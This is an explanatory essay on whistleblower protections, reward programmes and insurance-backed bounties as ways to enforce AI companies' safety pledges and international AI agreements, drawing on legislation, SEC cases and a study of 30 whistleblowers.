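OpenAI once asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI.

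Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain common in the technology industry. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against whistleblowers, but LawAI points out that an employee cannot be sure of this in advance, and the threat of a lawsuit may keep her quiet. She could also be sued for revealing trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports that her company has broken a purely voluntary pledge may therefore have no immunity.

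Foreign employees also risk losing their right to stay in the country. A worker on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, she would first have to complain to the Labor Department, and could sue only if it had not reached a final decision after 180 days. She might have to leave the United States four months before she could sue. Ganz and Koch suggest letting such workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened.

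### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to find out what leads people to report. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to answer 58 questions, which typically took between 90 minutes and three hours. Many of their results are ranges because the sources lacked some of the information.

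At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed. Half first told someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases and unjustly fired at least a fifth of the whistleblowers. Four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of at least 17%.

Beri and Baker found a moral motive in 26 of the 30 cases and could not tell in the other four. Money played some part in eight cases and a grudge in at least ten. But only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the study provides little evidence of how others would have responded to a reward. The most common reasons for hesitating were fear of retaliation, fear of losing friends or status, and doubt that anyone would act on the report, each present in at least 40% of cases.

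These figures come from people who succeeded and became well known. The lists leave out employees who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, and those whose reports went nowhere. If the people most afraid of retaliation never came forward, the study understates how strongly fear deters reporting. Only four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but that number may be low because people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of famous names. Beri and Baker tried to correct for some of this by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent.

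The sample is also small. Money played a part in eight of the 30 cases, so even if the lists were representative, the true share could plausibly be from about 12% to 46%. The study is good evidence that conscience matters to many whistleblowers, but it cannot show how many more people would report for $10 million.

Beri and Baker therefore rely mainly on economic theory and experiments for their recommendations about money. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the sanction than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays, unless sanctions are so large that the SEC's share would be enough. AI companies stand to gain a great deal from breaking rules, and their employees have a lot to lose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The industry is also small and close-knit, so a whistleblower may lose most of her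 friends along with her job.

A higher reward percentage helps only when the fine is already large. The engineer who needs $45 million would get it from a $150 million fine at 30%, or from a $90 million fine at 50%. However, Beri and Baker warn that introducing very large sanctions and rewards all at once could make companies resist other regulation, including audits. They suggest that a gradual start may work better.

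Some of their other proposals would cost little by comparison. They want an AI whistleblower office with enough staff to sort good tips from bad, a way to report anonymously, and advisers who can tell employees whether what they have seen is likely to be a violation. This advice would be especially useful for safety pledges because they are often vague.

### Rewards for exposing chip smugglers

The reward legislation closest to AI safety is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, an export bill that the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get round the restrictions. Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks that have each made deals worth more than $100 million.

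If someone's original information led to a fine for breaking export control law, the bill would pay them 10% to 30% of the amount collected. People who are not American citizens could also claim awards, which matters because much of the smuggling passes through other countries. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, but they would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury and might have to give their names to collect an award. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation.

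Fines from cases that whistleblowers started would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay for the awards and the programme's costs. Until the first fines arrived, the department would have to fund the programme from its existing budget. This avoids asking Congress for money, but if fines were slow to arrive, the office would be short of staff when it most needed to win people's trust.

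Export control law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million deal could bring a $200 million fine and a whistleblower award of $20 million to $60 million. With a 20% chance of success, the award would be worth $4 million to $12 million on average. A warehouse manager would probably find that far more tempting than a highly paid AI engineer would. But the award depends on the money collected, and many smugglers work through shell companies that own almost nothing.

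The bill would not cover safety pledges, since skipping a safety test breaks no export rule. Legislators could copy it for AI safety law, but they would need to change its restriction on awards to compliance and audit staff. The bill generally denies awards to people who learned of a violation through internal compliance or audit work, unless they reported it internally at least 120 days earlier or another exception applies. At an AI developer, the staff who check whether safety tests took place may be the only people who know that one was skipped.

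The House still has to pass the bill. Its Foreign Affairs Committee sent its own version to the full House on April 22, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and there is no public record of a vote since. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* notes that the House version, as introduced, would pay awards only for fines above $1 million. The Senate text sets no minimum. In July, Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed three other chip bills expected to become part of the Senate's defence bill, but did not list this one.

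### An SEC award for false safety statements

An employee of a publicly traded developer may already qualify for a reward for exposing a hidden breach. If Anthropic told investors that it ran a certain test on every model and an engineer proved that it had not, the SEC could treat the statement as securities fraud and pay the engineer an award if the sanctions exceeded $1 million. An employee of OpenAI could make a similar claim, although OpenAI is private.

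The SEC has punished false safety statements before. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. A whistleblower award at the usual 10% to 30% would have been $20 million to $60 million, as in the chip example. With a 20% chance of success, that might be just enough to persuade the engineer to report.

A skipped test that has hurt nobody makes a much weaker case. The SEC would have to show that the false statement mattered to investors, which could be difficult without an accident. In the SEC's first cases against firms that exaggerated their use of AI, in 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000, which was still too little for a whistleblower award.

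Where an employee reports affects her protection as well as her eligibility for an award. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the strongest safeguards in the Dodd-Frank Act, which include double back pay, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer fired after complaining only to her manager would have to rely on weaker laws. In 2024 former OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements broke the agency's rule against silencing whistleblowers.

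### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a much broader use of rewards, called fine-insured bounties. The government would set a fine for each crime and require everyone to carry insurance that would pay it. The offender's insurer would also pay for a bounty to anyone who proved the crime in court. Since anyone could bring a case, enforcement would not depend on a regulator having time or a prosecutor being willing to risk ruining a large company.

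Some people worried about AI have suggested using these bounties to enforce a ban on dangerous AI development. A secret project needs researchers, data-centre staff and suppliers, and each of them would know that any of the others could become rich by exposing it. Hanson doubts that AI will suddenly improve itself beyond human control, but in 2023 he suggested requiring insurance against this, with extra damages for smaller accidents that resembled its early stages.

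The law could require each AI developer to insure against a $2 billion fine for breaking its safety pledge. A start-up with $50 million could not pay that fine, but its insurer could. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the start-up breaks its pledge, and that bounties raise the chance of detecting a breach to 25%. The insurer would then pay $50 million on average, so it would charge at least that much. If an inspector inside the company would cut the chance of a breach to 1%, the average payment would fall to $5 million, and the insurer could offer a large discount to a start-up that let the inspector in. A start-up that no insurer would cover could not operate.

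The bounty makes the inspector worth paying for. If the chance of detection were only 2%, the inspector would save the insurer $3.6 million instead of $45 million.

Insurance also creates an opportunity for fraud. The start-up could skip a test, have a friend prove it in court, and share the bounty the insurer pays. To make this unprofitable, the start-up would have to pay a share of the fine at least as large as the bounty. Since it has $50 million in assets, the bounty could be at most about $50 million, barely more than the engineer needs. The start-up's share of the fine would also be too small to deter a breach worth $500 million, so preventing the breach would depend on the insurer's inspector.

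Rewards for convictions can also lead to false accusations. In eighteenth-century England, the government paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, and a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel staged robberies to collect the money, sending innocent or easily led young men to their deaths. An engineer at an AI developer could delete the record of a test and then report that nobody had run it. A bounty law would therefore need to penalize false reports and have an outside body keep copies of test records.

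Entrapment is harder to prevent. The law could deny the bounty to a manager who pressed her team to skip a test and then reported the breach, but if she only hinted at it in a meeting, there would be little evidence against her.

Bounty hunters might also spy on a developer to prove that its security was poor, and end up stealing the model weights that the pledge was meant to protect. The chips bill generally bars awards for information obtained by a crime, and a bounty law would need the same rule. Courts would have to hear some evidence in secret, because test results can describe how to misuse a model.

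Insurers could cover a $2 billion fine more easily than a $25 billion one, but none could cover a fine equal to the harm from a global catastrophe. In 1975 the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner pointed out that if the person who proves the offence keeps the whole fine, a larger fine attracts more private enforcers, and society may spend too much on catching offenders. Setting the bounty below the fine would limit this, though too much enforcement seems fairly unlikely for hidden breaches of safety pledges.

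### Reporting a government that breaks a treaty

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would be tempted, as companies are, to carry on secretly while benefiting from the others' restraint. Beri and Baker suggest that an international whistleblower programme could reduce this temptation by making discovery more likely.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, treats whistleblower programmes as one part of a larger system for checking projects that use thousands of advanced chips. They describe six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They caution that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse.

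Several weak detection methods can be useful in combination. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 32% chance of detection was enough to make secret progress no more attractive than cooperation. Six independent methods, each with a 6.2% chance of catching a violation, would together reach 32%. But a government determined to cheat would try to defeat several methods at once, for example by building a hidden data centre with unregistered chips and staffing it with people it trusted. The monitoring devices would then be useless, and detection would depend on spies and insiders.

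Insiders would need much more than protection from dismissal, because a government can imprison a whistleblower or threaten her family, and may also control the courts she would normally turn to. A serious programme would have to offer safe passage and a new home abroad, probably also for her relatives. Beri and Baker recommend that people who report violations in other countries receive S visas, which the United States grants to foreign informants.

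The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can keep such a secret. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons, then built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it, but they got their first detailed account from inside only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The number of people who knew, n in the detection formula, was very large, but each had almost no chance of reporting safely.

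A rival country could also send a false informant to damage a competitor or get inspectors into the competitor's laboratories. An agreement could therefore let a credible report trigger an inspection but impose penalties only if the inspectors found independent evidence.
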